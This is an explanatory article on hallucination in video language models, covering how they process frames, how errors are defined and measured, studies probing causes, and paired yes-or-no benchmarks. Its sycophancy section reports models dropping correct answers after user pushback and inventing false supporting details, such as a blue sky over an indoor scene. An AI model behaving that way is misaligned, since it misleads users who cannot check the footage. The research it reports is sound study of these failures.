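# Hallucination in video language models: what it looks like, how it is detected, and whether preference training reduces it

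## What is a video language model, and what counts as a hallucination?

A video language model is a program that takes a video and a written request, such as a question about the footage or an instruction to describe it, and answers in text. Some models also take the soundtrack. Examples include Google's Gemini models, Alibaba's Qwen models, and a number of smaller systems from universities. People use them to caption and search video libraries, answer questions about long recordings, and describe films to viewers who cannot see them.

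The answers read well and much of what they state is right, but a model will also describe, just as fluently, a second person who was never in the room or an action that nobody performed. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Two practical questions are how to detect a false statement in free prose and whether further training on pairs of better and worse answers removes it without making the descriptions vaguer or less accurate elsewhere. Both questions depend on how the models work and on the definition of "hallucination", which varies from paper to paper.

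### From footage to text

Most of these models have three parts, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, set out in a survey of the field. An encoder, a neural network for images or video, turns frames into vectors, long lists of numbers that stand for what is in the picture. A connector converts these vectors into a form that a language model can take, and often thins them out on the way. The language model, the same kind of network that runs a text chatbot, receives the result along with the request and writes the answer. For a clip with frames x₁ to x_T, the first two steps are

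z₁, …, z_L = P(E(x₁, …, x_T)),

where E is the encoder, P the connector and L the number of vectors left at the end. The field calls these L vectors video tokens, after the word fragments (tokens) that a language model reads and writes.

Before the model processes a video, software picks which frames to give it. A 60-second clip at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. If the model accepts 32, it gets 1.8 percent of them, or about one every two seconds. A slow scene loses little because neighboring frames are nearly alike, but a glass that slips, falls and breaks within a second can be missed entirely. As Wu and colleagues write, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

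Models sample so few frames because each one takes up many tokens. Google's developer documentation gives a figure of 258 tokens per frame at the higher of two resolutions. At that rate, all 1,800 frames of the one-minute clip would take about 464,000 tokens, nearly half of the million-token window that the larger Gemini models have for the video, request and answer together. So Gemini by default takes one frame per second, which, according to the same documentation, may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for testing the recognition of specialized actions, used the recommended settings for each model it tested, which were two frames per second for Qwen3-VL and at most 48 frames, however long the video, for InternVL3.5-8B. A fixed maximum misses more as the video gets longer, since 48 frames spread over ten minutes are more than twelve seconds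 apart.

On September 1, 2026, Doshi and Lučić announced in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* a mode in which the model requests stretches of the video at a frame rate that suits the question. They report up to 88 percent fewer tokens and up to 7 percent higher accuracy. Fixed sampling remains the default in Google's programming interface, so developers have to switch the new mode on. However, Wu and colleagues note that in systems of this kind, a wrong first hypothesis can lead the model to request the wrong part of the recording.

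*VideoChat3* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) releases the weights, code and training data of a small model with four billion parameters, which makes it easier to follow what happens to the sampled frames. The model's encoder takes the frames in groups of four and cuts each frame into patches. Every patch in a group can exchange information with every other, across space and time, which lets the encoder register movement. The encoder then pools the four frames into one and merges each two-by-two block of patches, reducing the number of tokens sixteenfold. The 32 frames from the example's one-minute video therefore reach the language model in as many tokens as two uncompressed frames would fill. Most older designs encode each frame as a separate still and leave the language model to work out the motion. Li and colleagues argue that modeling motion earlier loses less information, but any compression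 on this scale can still erase a small object or a short event.

The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the video tokens z, the request q and the text it has already produced, so that the probability of a whole answer y₁, …, y_N is

p(y | z, q) = ∏ p(y_i | y₁, …, y_{i−1}, z, q).

This formula does not require any word to be based on a frame. If the frames don't show what happened between two samples, the model still has to produce a next token, and it will fall back on its language prior, which is the expectation it has learned from text and captions about what usually goes with what. A wrong word also becomes part of the context for all the words after it.

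### How the models learn

Developers train video language models in stages. In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, the encoder learns from images or video, and the two then learn to work together on captioned images and clips. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. In preference training, developers supply two answers to the same request about the same video, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this.

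Papers divide training into different stages. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) splits pretraining into a stage for the encoder alone and a stage that aligns it with language, and its outline ends at fine-tuning. VideoChat3 also ends at fine-tuning, with no preference stage. It trains on about 11 million captioned images and clips, then on nearly 14 million further samples, mostly questions with answers. Some of this material is machine-written. Li and colleagues had a much larger model expand short human labels into full answers. They acknowledged that it might add fluent but unsupported details, and used the same model to filter these out by comparing each answer with its original label. This filter compares only text, so it could let through a detail that the label neither confirms nor rules out.

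Preference training does not inherently favor true answers either. Wu and colleagues judge that it makes a model more faithful to the video only to the extent that the feedback distinguishes content grounded in the video from fluent but made-up content.

### Where the boundary lies

Suppose a clip shows a woman kneading dough at a kitchen table and ends with the dough still there. If a model writes "a man kneads dough", it contradicts the footage, and everyone would call that a hallucination. If it writes "she then puts the bread in the oven", it describes something the clip doesn't show, which could count as a contradiction or only as an unsupported statement.

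Published definitions of video hallucination disagree. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines it as plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence. *Models See Hallucinations* (Liu and Wan, 2023) also includes text that describes something not appearing in the video. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) defines it as content that "misaligns with observable video evidence", which could fit either definition.

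The two definitions differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Huang and colleagues' definition seems to exclude claims with no visual evidence, yet such claims make up one of the two main branches of their checklist for sorting hallucinations. This is probably because a description implicitly claims that the video shows what it describes. Read that way, the oven sentence is false of the complete clip, which shows no such thing. Claims that the footage could never settle remain in dispute, such as what the woman did before the recording began or why she is baking. The broad definition, under which a hallucination is any plausible-sounding statement that the video contradicts or does not support, is more useful because it covers the oven sentence without an argument over whether absence amounts to contradiction.

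The term "hallucination" can also be applied too broadly. The evaluation behind *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a model that takes both sound and pictures as input, gives a language model a list of the events in each clip and counts any described event missing from the list as hallucinated. If a cat crosses the kitchen floor and the annotators did not write it down, a correct mention of the cat counts as a hallucination. This rule checks the description against the list rather than the video, so its accuracy depends on how well the annotators recorded the events.

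Inferences are also hard to classify. If a woman yawns and rubs her eyes, most viewers would accept "She looks tired," even though that goes beyond what a frame literally contains. They would probably not accept "She is tired after a night shift" on the same evidence. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected 1,144 descriptions that six current models had written of 196 short clips. They counted a claim about intent, emotion, identity, cause or relationship as an error only where the video did not support it. Reading segment by segment, they found at least one such unsupported inference in 4.9 percent of descriptions and at least one misstated observable fact in 33.9 percent. A stricter or looser view of inference would therefore probably not change the overall count much, at least on short clips. Both figures are minimums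 because annotators labeled errors only in text they had rejected. Nobody measured how far two annotators working independently would agree on which inferences were errors.

Errors about the outside world are a separate matter. If the model's output includes the claim that bakers first made this kind of loaf in 1850, no footage could confirm or refute it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (adherence to the input). Work on text often calls failures of either kind hallucinations, and this is explicit in *HAD* (2025), a set of models for detecting hallucinations in text. For video, the relevant standard is faithfulness, and a description can be faithful without being factual. Nine of the clips that Khedia and colleagues used run backwards, and a faithful description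 of a reversed clip may have to report something that could not happen.

An omission is something important that the description leaves out. It is not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false, but it may leave a listener just as misinformed. The two often occur together. In one clip from the same study, a person sprinkles liquid on a cloth and wipes a tiled wall. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the person's two hands as two people who "squeeze and twist the fabric together" and did not mention the cleaning.

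### Precision and recall

Grading a description takes two numbers because it can include false claims or leave things out. Precision is the share of its claims that are true, and hallucination lowers it. If a description makes ten claims and eight are true, its precision is 80 percent. Recall is the share of things worth mentioning in the video that the description covers, and omission lowers it. If the video has sixteen such things and each of the eight true claims covers a different one, recall is 50 percent.

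If the description is cut to its five safest claims, all true, precision rises to 100 percent and the hallucinations are gone, but recall drops to 31 percent. Judged by hallucination rate alone, this would be an improvement. Liu and Wan scored only precision and told their annotators to disregard completeness, which is reasonable for studying errors but doesn't show which model describes a video better. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a test of captions for video with sound, scores both precision and recall because terse captions do badly on recall and long speculative ones do badly on precision. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a real example, a captioning model with the best precision of the open models compared on one standard test but recall 4.5 points below that of a much larger rival.

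A model can make fewer factual errors than another without leaving more out. Among the models that Khedia and colleagues compared, Qwen3.8-Max had factual errors in 24.9 percent of its descriptions and important omissions in 16.6 percent. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B did worse on both, at 46.4 and 19.3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the shortest descriptions and left out the most, but its factual error rate was only middling, at 30.3 percent.

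The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted. In the captions that Liu and Wan examined, which came from models now long out of date, 87.8 percent of paragraphs, 57.0 percent of sentences and 15.2 percent of words contained factual errors. *NOAH* (2025), a test built from edited videos, reports one rate for captions with any hallucinated event and another for the events themselves.

### Who depends on the descriptions

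Low precision most harms people who can't check a description against another source. Blind and low-vision viewers follow films through audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen that fits between the lines of dialogue. Professional description is slow and expensive to write, so demand for automation is strong. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professional describers, one for German and one for Italian, mark errors in descriptions for five films without knowing which came from people. In Italian, the human descriptions averaged 0.4 errors each and those from a GPT-4o-based system averaged 2.6; in German, the figures were 0.1 and 1.1. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and with one annotator per language, the gap between the languages means little. The kind of error is more informative, because people mostly made mistakes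 in grammar or style, while the machine descriptions also included content unrelated to the scene, which the human ones never did.

A sighted person can check an AI description by looking at the screen. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes blind users as unable to confirm a description independently and as sometimes overestimating the system's reliability. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that they learn which errors a tool tends to make, and ask a sighted person when the stakes are high. These methods have limits. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used a prototype to identify common foods and caught only half of its mistakes, even after repeated tries. Those participants were holding the cans and packets, which isn't possible with objects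 in a film.

Hallucinations are worse when they are plausible, because they are harder to notice. *VideoA11y* (2025), a project on video description for blind viewers, gives an example in which an older model, GPT-4V, described a person "placing envelopes through a door's mail slot". The video contained no such action, but a listener would have had no reason to doubt the description, since envelopes do go through mail slots.

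## What do the errors look like, and what produces them?

In their survey, Huang and colleagues classify errors as distortions or fabrications. A distortion misdescribes something that is in the video, such as by putting two real events in the wrong order. A fabrication describes something for which the video holds no evidence, such as envelopes in a mail slot when the video shows none.

### Distortion and fabrication

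Many distortions concern time. A model may write that a man picked up his keys and then put on his coat when he put on his coat first. It may describe a short pause as a long wait, or report three somersaults when the gymnast did two. Other distortions merge separate things. The model may combine two people from different scenes into one person who performs both people's actions, or, in footage from a head-mounted camera, mistake the wearer for somebody else. It may also place an action from one scene in another, a particular risk in long videos. ELV-Halluc is a test for this error.

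Huang and colleagues sort fabrications by what prompts them. An object can lead a model to report an action that didn't happen. In the VideoHallu test, for example, a model may say that a watermelon breaks when someone shoots it, though it stays whole. A setting can lead a model to report an event that didn't happen, such as cooking in a kitchen or a collision on an ordinary stretch of road. A sound can lead a model to report something the video doesn't show. *AVHBench* (2024), which tests models that take both sound and pictures, checks among other things whether music leads a model to report a person dancing. Other tests use thunder without lightning, or a cheerful voice over a neutral face.

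Huang and colleagues distinguish distortion from fabrication by whether the video contains visual evidence of what the claim describes. Their boundary case is the sentence "The person is standing up." It is a distortion if the person visibly sits down and the model has reversed the movement, and a fabrication if the video shows no change between sitting and standing.

They describe the categories as mutually exclusive, but some errors seem to fit more than one. Suppose a woman opens an oven, looks inside and closes it, and the model writes that she puts bread in. The model could be distorting a visible action or fabricating one, depending on how much of the action must be on screen to count as evidence. The test also applies to the video as a person sees it, while the model receives only sampled frames. If someone sits down between two sampled frames and the model writes "standing up", the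 error counts as a distortion, even though the model had no more evidence than it would have for a fabrication.

Sorting fabrications by their trigger is also difficult because the sentence doesn't reveal what triggered it. If a model falsely describes bread going into an oven, the error may have been triggered by the dough, the kitchen or the sound of a metal door, and only an experiment can separate these.

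### Eight finer types

Chen and colleagues use a finer classification in VidHalLoc, a set of 2,000 paired true and false answers about real videos that they built for testing detectors. Five of their eight types concern things and their properties:

- existence: inventing an object or scene, or denying one that is there
- category: calling a basketball a soccer ball
- quantity: miscounting the things in view
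- attribute: describing a closed door as open, or a blue pen as red
- spatial relation: putting a cup to the left of a plate when it is on the right

The other three concern change:

- action: describing someone who pushes a cart as pulling it
- order: reversing two events that both happened
- camera: reporting that the camera zooms in when it zooms out

Huang and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for camera movement, and it leaves out wrong colors and other mistakes that a model could make about a still photograph. VidHalLoc has no separate type for a wrong duration or for two people merged into one.

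Two workers who independently sorted a sample of VidHalLoc items by error type agreed 96.6 percent of the time. They agreed least on order (93 percent) and camera movement (94 percent). Each false answer came from changing a single detail to fit a chosen type, so agreement would probably be lower on the messier errors in ordinary model prose.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A short clip begins with a woman in a blue apron washing her hands. She then kneads dough at a kitchen table while a radio plays, stopping twice to sprinkle flour on it. A second woman comes in, puts a jar on the table and leaves. The camera slowly zooms out, and the clip ends with the dough still on the table. A model describes all this in five sentences:

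| The model's sentence | What is wrong | Distortion or fabrication | VidHalLoc type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The camera zooms in on a woman in a red apron." | The camera zooms out, and the apron is blue. | Two distortions, if the term covers camera work and color | Camera; attribute |
| "She kneads dough, sprinkling flour on it three times, and then washes her hands." | She sprinkles flour twice, and she washed her hands first. | Two distortions: count and order | No exact match for a repeated action; order |
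| "She puts a jar on the table." | The second woman did that. | Distortion: two people merged | No exact match |
| "Behind her, a man dances to the radio." | There is no man, and nobody dances. | Fabrication, perhaps prompted by the music | Existence |
| "Finally, she puts the bread in the oven." | The dough never leaves the table. | Fabrication, prompted by the dough or the kitchen | Action |

The error in the sentence about the jar is probably the hardest to catch. A woman does put the jar on the table, so only someone who keeps track of who is who would notice the mistake. The sentence about the flour also contains a true claim, that she kneads dough, which a reader would lose by rejecting the whole sentence.

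### An early count of the types

In 2023, Liu and Wan had three graduate students mark errors in captions that eight systems had written for 300 videos. Liu and Wan then categorized the words and phrases that came up as errors at least twice. In videos of everyday activities, 38.3 percent of the errors concerned actions, 25.6 percent people (the wrong gender or age, for instance), 19.6 percent objects, and 6.6 percent adjectives such as colors and numbers. In cooking videos, 92.7 percent concerned objects, probably because these videos mostly show one person handling a series of ingredients that look alike.

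These figures are out of date. Another 5.5 percent of the errors in the everyday videos were garbled sentences such as "the bull is UNK", where UNK is a placeholder for a word missing from the system's vocabulary, which current models no longer produce. Two findings are less dated. The mix of errors depends heavily on the footage, so a breakdown from one collection of videos is a poor guide to another. People also agree more readily that a description is wrong than on where it is wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators of the everyday videos reached 0.74 when rating whole paragraphs and 0.56 when marking individual words.

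### Missing frames and missing motion

None of these counts explains why a model makes a given error. A correlation is weak evidence of a cause. If models attend less to the video when they answer wrongly, for example, a confusing video might cause both. An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researcher changes one thing about the video, the model or the request, holds the rest fixed, and counts the errors again. Some proposed causes of hallucination have much more of this kind of evidence than others.

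Huang and colleagues attribute distortion mainly to motion cues that are lost when a model encodes frames as separate stills and pools the results. They add that in long videos, models also lose track of who and what appeared earlier. This is plausible, but their survey bases it on the design of the models and on other people's work. A clean test would give a model the same frames and change only its ability to detect movement between them.

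Two comparisons come close to isolating motion, but neither does. Three of the systems Liu and Wan examined on cooking videos shared the same basic design but differed in how much video and text their visual features were pretrained on. The system without this pretraining got 26.1 percent of its sentences right, the next 38.0 percent, and the one pretrained on the largest collection 49.0 percent. Better visual features evidently helped, but nearly all the errors on cooking videos concerned objects, so the gain probably had little to do with movement.

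The other comparison comes from *NOAH*, the test built from edited videos, which includes runs with different numbers of sampled frames. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, hallucinated an average of 27.8 percent of the events in each description with 8 frames and 22.4 percent with 32. The rate for mPLUG-Owl3, another open model, fell from 36.7 percent with 8 frames to 21.5 percent with 64. A third, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, improved up to 32 frames and then got slightly worse. Because these runs varied the number of frames directly, they support the view that a model hallucinates less when it is given more of the video. But extra frames add objects, people and whole events as well as motion, so the results are only indirect evidence that lost motion causes hallucinations.

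### The pull of a coherent story

When the frames leave a gap, the model fills it from its language prior. *NOAH* tests one version of this idea, which it calls the narrative prior, a tendency to produce a coherent storyline even where the footage doesn't support one. In one example, a model given a resort commercial invents an event that links two unconnected scenes. In another, a model describing a vacuum cleaner commercial omits a shot of a noise meter that interrupts the story.

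To study this in a controlled way, *NOAH* takes 1,000 videos with several labeled events each and inserts a clip from somewhere else. The clip goes at the start, in the middle or at the end, and is very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the rest of the video. The nine combinations yield 9,000 edited videos, averaging a little over three minutes. Not every inserted clip contradicts the surrounding story, since a very similar one may fit in quite well. A language model then splits the video model's description of each edited video into events and compares these with the labeled ones.

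Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated at least one event in 44.2 percent of its descriptions of these edited videos, and GPT-4o did so in 49.4 percent. The open models ranged from 67.0 to 88.8 percent. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear from these scores how much the editing contributed to the errors.

A smaller experiment addresses that. Three open models described each original video from eight frames, and then described it again from the same eight frames plus one frame of the inserted clip. The average share of hallucinated events rose for all three:

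| Model | Original video | With one inserted frame |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9% | 26.6% |

The direction is consistent, but the increases are small, and most of the hallucinations already occurred with the unedited video. The increases could also be simple guessing errors. A model that gets a single frame of the inserted clip has to guess what is happening in it, and a wrong guess counts as a hallucinated event whether or not it makes the story smoother.

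This problem is more serious in the experiment on omissions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video left out 68.4 percent of the inserted clip's events when it was given the clip alone, and 83.0 percent when the clip was part of a longer video. *NOAH* attributes the difference to the influence of the surrounding story. But the model received eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second, so it would probably have left out more events even if the surrounding story had no effect.

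The results for different types of clip don't settle the matter either. LLaVA-OneVision hallucinated more when the inserted clip closely resembled the rest of the video. A similar clip may be easier to work into the story, but it is also easier to mistake for part of the original footage. For Video-LLaVA, position mattered more than similarity, and clips at the end of the video caused the most hallucination.

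*NOAH* also looks at when the clip affects the writing. For each token y_t in a description, it compares the model's probabilities given the original video V_o with those given the edited video V_c:

D_t = D_KL( p(y_t | V_o) ‖ p(y_t | V_c) ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero where the clip makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. Video-LLaVA's probabilities hardly changed unless the clip came at the end, which *NOAH* takes as a sign that the model ignores the clip to keep its story coherent. LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities changed more, and they changed throughout the description when the clip came in the middle or at the end. *NOAH* takes this partly as a sign that the model relies less on the narrative prior and partly as a sign that the prior reshapes the whole description. The measurement is a weak test of the prior's influence,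 since both a small change and a large one can count as evidence for it.

The evidence for the narrative prior comes from intervention. Adding a foreign clip increases hallucination somewhat, but it is still unclear why.

### The anchor frame

Another possible cause lies in how the language model distributes its attention. At each step it assigns a weight to every token it has read, and a token with a larger weight has more influence on what comes next. Adding up the weights for all the tokens of one frame gives that frame's share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, call the frame with the largest share the anchor frame. If a_i(l) is the share of frame i in layer l of the network, and 𝓛 is the set of layers examined, the anchor is the frame

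κ = arg max_i (1/|𝓛|) Σ_{l ∈ 𝓛} a_i(l).

The anchor tends to sit at the same position from video to video, regardless of where the important action is. In one example, Video-LLaVA concentrates on the first of eight frames, which shows an old radio on a counter. Asked whether a man pours himself coffee before the radio appears, the model wrongly answers yes.

Liu and colleagues replaced the anchor frame with a completely black image before the encoder processed it. Both models they tested this way, Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, still gave most of their attention to that frame's position, which is evidence that position matters more than content.

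It is less certain that attending heavily to one frame, the anchor, causes hallucinations. In another intervention, Liu and colleagues blocked the language model's access to a single frame in nearly all its layers and tested it on VideoHallucer, which pairs each ordinary question with one about a false version of events. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 27.12 percent with nothing blocked and 29.29 percent with the anchor blocked. Blocking a random frame lowered the score to 26.61 percent, and blocking the fourth frame, which was not the anchor, lowered it to 25.30 percent. It is odd that the model did better without the frame it attends to most, but the gain was only about two points, so nearly all the errors remained.

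Their remedy, Decoder-side Temporal Rebalancing, provides further evidence, some of it against their own explanation. It works on the raw attention scores, which the model turns into weights. In the later layers, it changes the score z_j of each video token j in frame i to

z_j + b_i |z_j|, where b_i = α + β g_i.

Here g_i is 0 for the frame with the highest score and close to 1 for the frame with the lowest. The constant α gives every frame the same boost, while β gives low-scoring frames an extra boost. If uneven attention causes the errors, most of the reduction in errors should come from β.

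Liu and colleagues tried the two parts separately on Video-LLaVA, using the VideoHallucer questions about objects and time:

| Setting | Anchor frame's share of attention to frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.6% | 21.26% |
| Equal boost for all frames (α) | 55.8% | 37.59% |
| Extra boost for neglected frames (β) | 49.0% | 28.59% |
| Both | 19.5% | 43.22% |

The β setting evens out attention more than the α setting does, but improves accuracy by less than half as much. Much of the benefit seems to come from more attention to the video as a whole. Liu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since video tokens make up most of the input but receive a small share of attention in most layers. Evening out attention may still help, because combining the two settings worked best. There is good evidence that the anchor frame's position is fixed in these models, but its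 effect on the answers looks modest, so it is too early to call the anchor frame a main cause of hallucination.

### Sound and sight

When a model takes both video and audio, either can mislead it about the other. Of these two errors, Huang and colleagues have a category only for sounds that prompt false claims about the picture, although there is better evidence of pictures prompting false claims about sound.

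*SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when speech doesn't match the picture. It used cooking videos in which a narrator describes what is happening, and for half of the questions it replaced the soundtrack with one from another video. The models had to say whether the speech described the visual events. Most of the open models scored around 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. They tended to answer yes even when the speech and the video were as different as boiling noodles and frying meat patties. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.10 percent.

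Swapping the soundtrack is an intervention, but a model that answers yes to everything may just be biased toward yes. The result shows that these models fail to detect the mismatch, but not that they would include the false narration when describing the picture. Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing this with other questions, such as whether an object the narrator mentions is visible. They also test timing, because a narrator can say "roll out the dough" well before or after it happens, and a model that relies on the narration will put the action at the wrong moment. Open models scored close to chance on several of the six question types.

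*Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (Seth, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests four models with 1,000 questions about the sounds in 300 first-person videos. Some questions concern sounds that are present, and others concern sounds that would suit the scene but are absent. For example, the question might be where the hissing comes from in a kitchen where nothing is frying, and the right answer is that there is no hissing. On questions about absent sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of the four models, was right 27.3 percent of the time for sounds that the wearer's own actions might make and 39.5 percent of the time for background sounds. When the sounds were present, it scored 56.2 and 63.4 percent, respectively.

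The picture can't explain all of these low scores. The question "Where is the music coming from?" presupposes music, and a model may accept that premise as it would in any leading question. VideoLLaMA2, another of the four, answered that the music came from the person's handbag. The labels are also imperfect. Seth and colleagues started from soundtrack captions written by Qwen2.5-Omni itself, so a real sound that the captions missed could count as absent. The scored test is therefore correlational. Seth and colleagues do report one small intervention, in which they removed the soundtrack and VideoLLaMA2 still described the sounds in nearly the same words. In their example, it described digging both times, apparently because digging tools were in view.

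Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) present much stronger evidence that sight can override sound in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* They asked models to describe what they saw and heard in 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack from a different clip. A judge model compared the descriptions with human captions of the sound. A small version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60 percent for fidelity to the sound with the original soundtracks and 23 percent with swapped ones.

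They then looked for the missing sounds inside the model. They decoded its internal representations of the audio into words and found "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. By this measure, the model had registered 61.4 percent of the sound events, but most of that information never reached the description. In the first few layers, 40 to 50 percent of the attention from the words being written went to the audio. In later layers, this share fell almost to zero, while attention to the video rose to between 20 and 40 percent.

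Those attention figures are only correlational, so Selvakumar and colleagues tested the cause by blocking attention inside the model. When they stopped the generated words from attending to the video in the deeper layers, the model described the swapped soundtracks more accurately. When they blocked attention to the audio on ordinary clips, its descriptions of the sound got no worse, which suggests that it had been guessing the sounds from the picture. Together, the swapped-soundtrack and blocking experiments make this reliance on the picture one of the best-supported causes.

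The source of the bias is less clear. Selvakumar and colleagues found that the model's word probabilities closely resemble those of the vision-and-language model it was built on, and suggest that training taught it too little about sound. Their comparison is correlational, but a result from the group behind the first-person study fits their explanation. In *EgoAVU*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that combine sound and sight, and report relative improvements of up to 113 percent on their own test.

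### Text on the screen

Videos often contain text, such as subtitles, banners and captions added by the uploader. This text usually matches the picture, so a model that relies on it will usually be right. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the text doesn't match the picture.

The VisualTextTrap benchmark has 6,057 multiple-choice items. Its videos appear without added text, with text that agrees with the picture, or with text that contradicts it. For the contradictory version, a language model writes a false statement matching one of the wrong answers, and the researchers overlay it on every frame. For example, a video of someone securing wooden beams might carry the words "a person cutting metal", and the video model must then identify what the person is doing. Because the footage stays the same, a change in the answer must come from the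 text.

With contradictory text, accuracy on two of the three sources of video was as follows. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

| Model | Videos from LLaVA-Video | Videos from TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 12.1% |

The score of 12.1 percent is the most informative because it is about half what random guessing would give, so the model must be following the text to the wrong answer. The larger Qwen model is less easily misled by the text than the small one, but on TemporalBench, which tests fine details of timing and movement, it too barely beats guessing.

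This is strong evidence of a cause, but it is less useful as a guide to everyday errors, because the false text stays on screen for the whole video and one of the answer options repeats it. Qi and colleagues didn't measure how often a stray banner would lead a model to include a false event in a free-form description.

### Giving in to pushback

The last cause is sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user says it is wrong. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GasVideo-1000, a set of 1,013 questions about videos. Two annotators had checked that each question could be answered from the footage. After the model answered, the user contradicted it with a flat denial, an appeal to authority or an expression of disappointment.

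Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.79 to 31.09 percent, and Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 64.09 to 18.02 percent. Tang and colleagues also calculated the share of initially correct answers that turned wrong, because accuracy can hide how often a model changes its answer. This share was 54.8 percent for Gemini and 71.9 percent for Qwen. Some smaller and older models switched from correct to wrong answers less often, so scale does not prevent these errors. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, accuracy fell less but still sharply, from 61.12 to 39.08 percent for Gemini.

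In some replies, the models gave reasons for the change. Qwen3-VL had correctly placed an athlete indoors, but after a denial it apologized and described "a bright, clear blue sky" behind the athletes. In another exchange, it took back a correct answer about a girl's long hair and blamed low lighting and motion blur. These reasons are also hallucinations, and they might well convince a user who can't see the video. Tang and colleagues give them as examples but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

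The video and the question stay the same, so the reversal must come from the user's reply. A neutral "Are you sure?" did less harm than an emotional message with an explicit denial. When Tang and colleagues instructed Gemini in advance to rely on the visual evidence, it abandoned only 8.7 percent of its correct answers. The evidence from the video was evidently still available to the model, much as the sounds were in Selvakumar and colleagues' experiment, and a few lines of text were enough to make the model use it. The same instruction did far less for Qwen3-VL, which still abandoned 64.0 percent.

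## What do yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests show, and what do they miss?

Many of the experiments on the causes of hallucination, and most claims that a new method reduces it, rely on questions with fixed answers. The model receives a video and a question and replies with a word or a letter, which a program checks against an answer key. These tests are easy to score, but a model can pick the right answer without relying on the video, and a model that passes can still write false descriptions.

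### Paired questions

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 questions about 948 videos, arranged in five sets of 200 pairs. Each pair has a basic question, whose correct answer is yes, and an altered one, whose correct answer is no. Three sets cover objects and their relations, the order and length of events, and details such as counts or on-screen text. The other two use how-to videos and lectures, and share the same basic questions. The altered questions in one of these sets add something that is true in general but absent from the video, while those in the other add something false.

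One item in the published *VideoHallucer* data uses a pancake recipe video from which the annotators cut the final step, pouring on the maple syrup. The basic question asks whether, based on the video, we should melt butter in a pan when we make pancakes, which the clip shows. The altered question asks the same about pouring maple syrup on top. The model earns credit for the pair only if it answers yes to the butter question and no to the syrup question. Since people usually put syrup on pancakes, a model that relies on its language prior will probably get the second question wrong.

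Pairing makes guessing unprofitable. Suppose a model ignores the video and says yes to every question with probability q. It gets the basic question right with probability q and the altered one with probability 1 − q, so its chance of getting the pair right is

q(1 − q).

This score is highest at q = ½, which is equivalent to flipping a coin and earns 25 percent. A model that always answers yes has q = 1 and scores zero. If each question counted separately, both strategies would score 50 percent. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), which tests for events placed in the wrong scene, uses pairs for the same reason.

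Some early models said yes to nearly everything. On the questions about time, VideoChatGPT, a model from 2023, got every basic question right and every altered question wrong, so it got no pairs right. Across all the questions, Video-LLaVA got 95.1 percent of the basic ones right, 20.3 percent of the altered ones and 17.8 percent of the pairs. The tendency persists in some newer systems. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) found that EVA, an agent that chooses which parts of a video to look at, got 88.25 percent of basic questions right, 45.83 percent of altered ones and 39.08 percent of pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, did worse on the basic questions (74.58 percent) but got more of the pairs right (49.58 percent).

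This yes-bias is partly an artifact of the test. The altered question introduces the false event, and a model that answers yes might never have mentioned syrup if asked to describe the clip. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to agree as well as poor perception. Some questions are also ambiguous, since a model that answers yes when asked whether we "should" add syrup may be giving sensible cooking advice rather than describing the clip.

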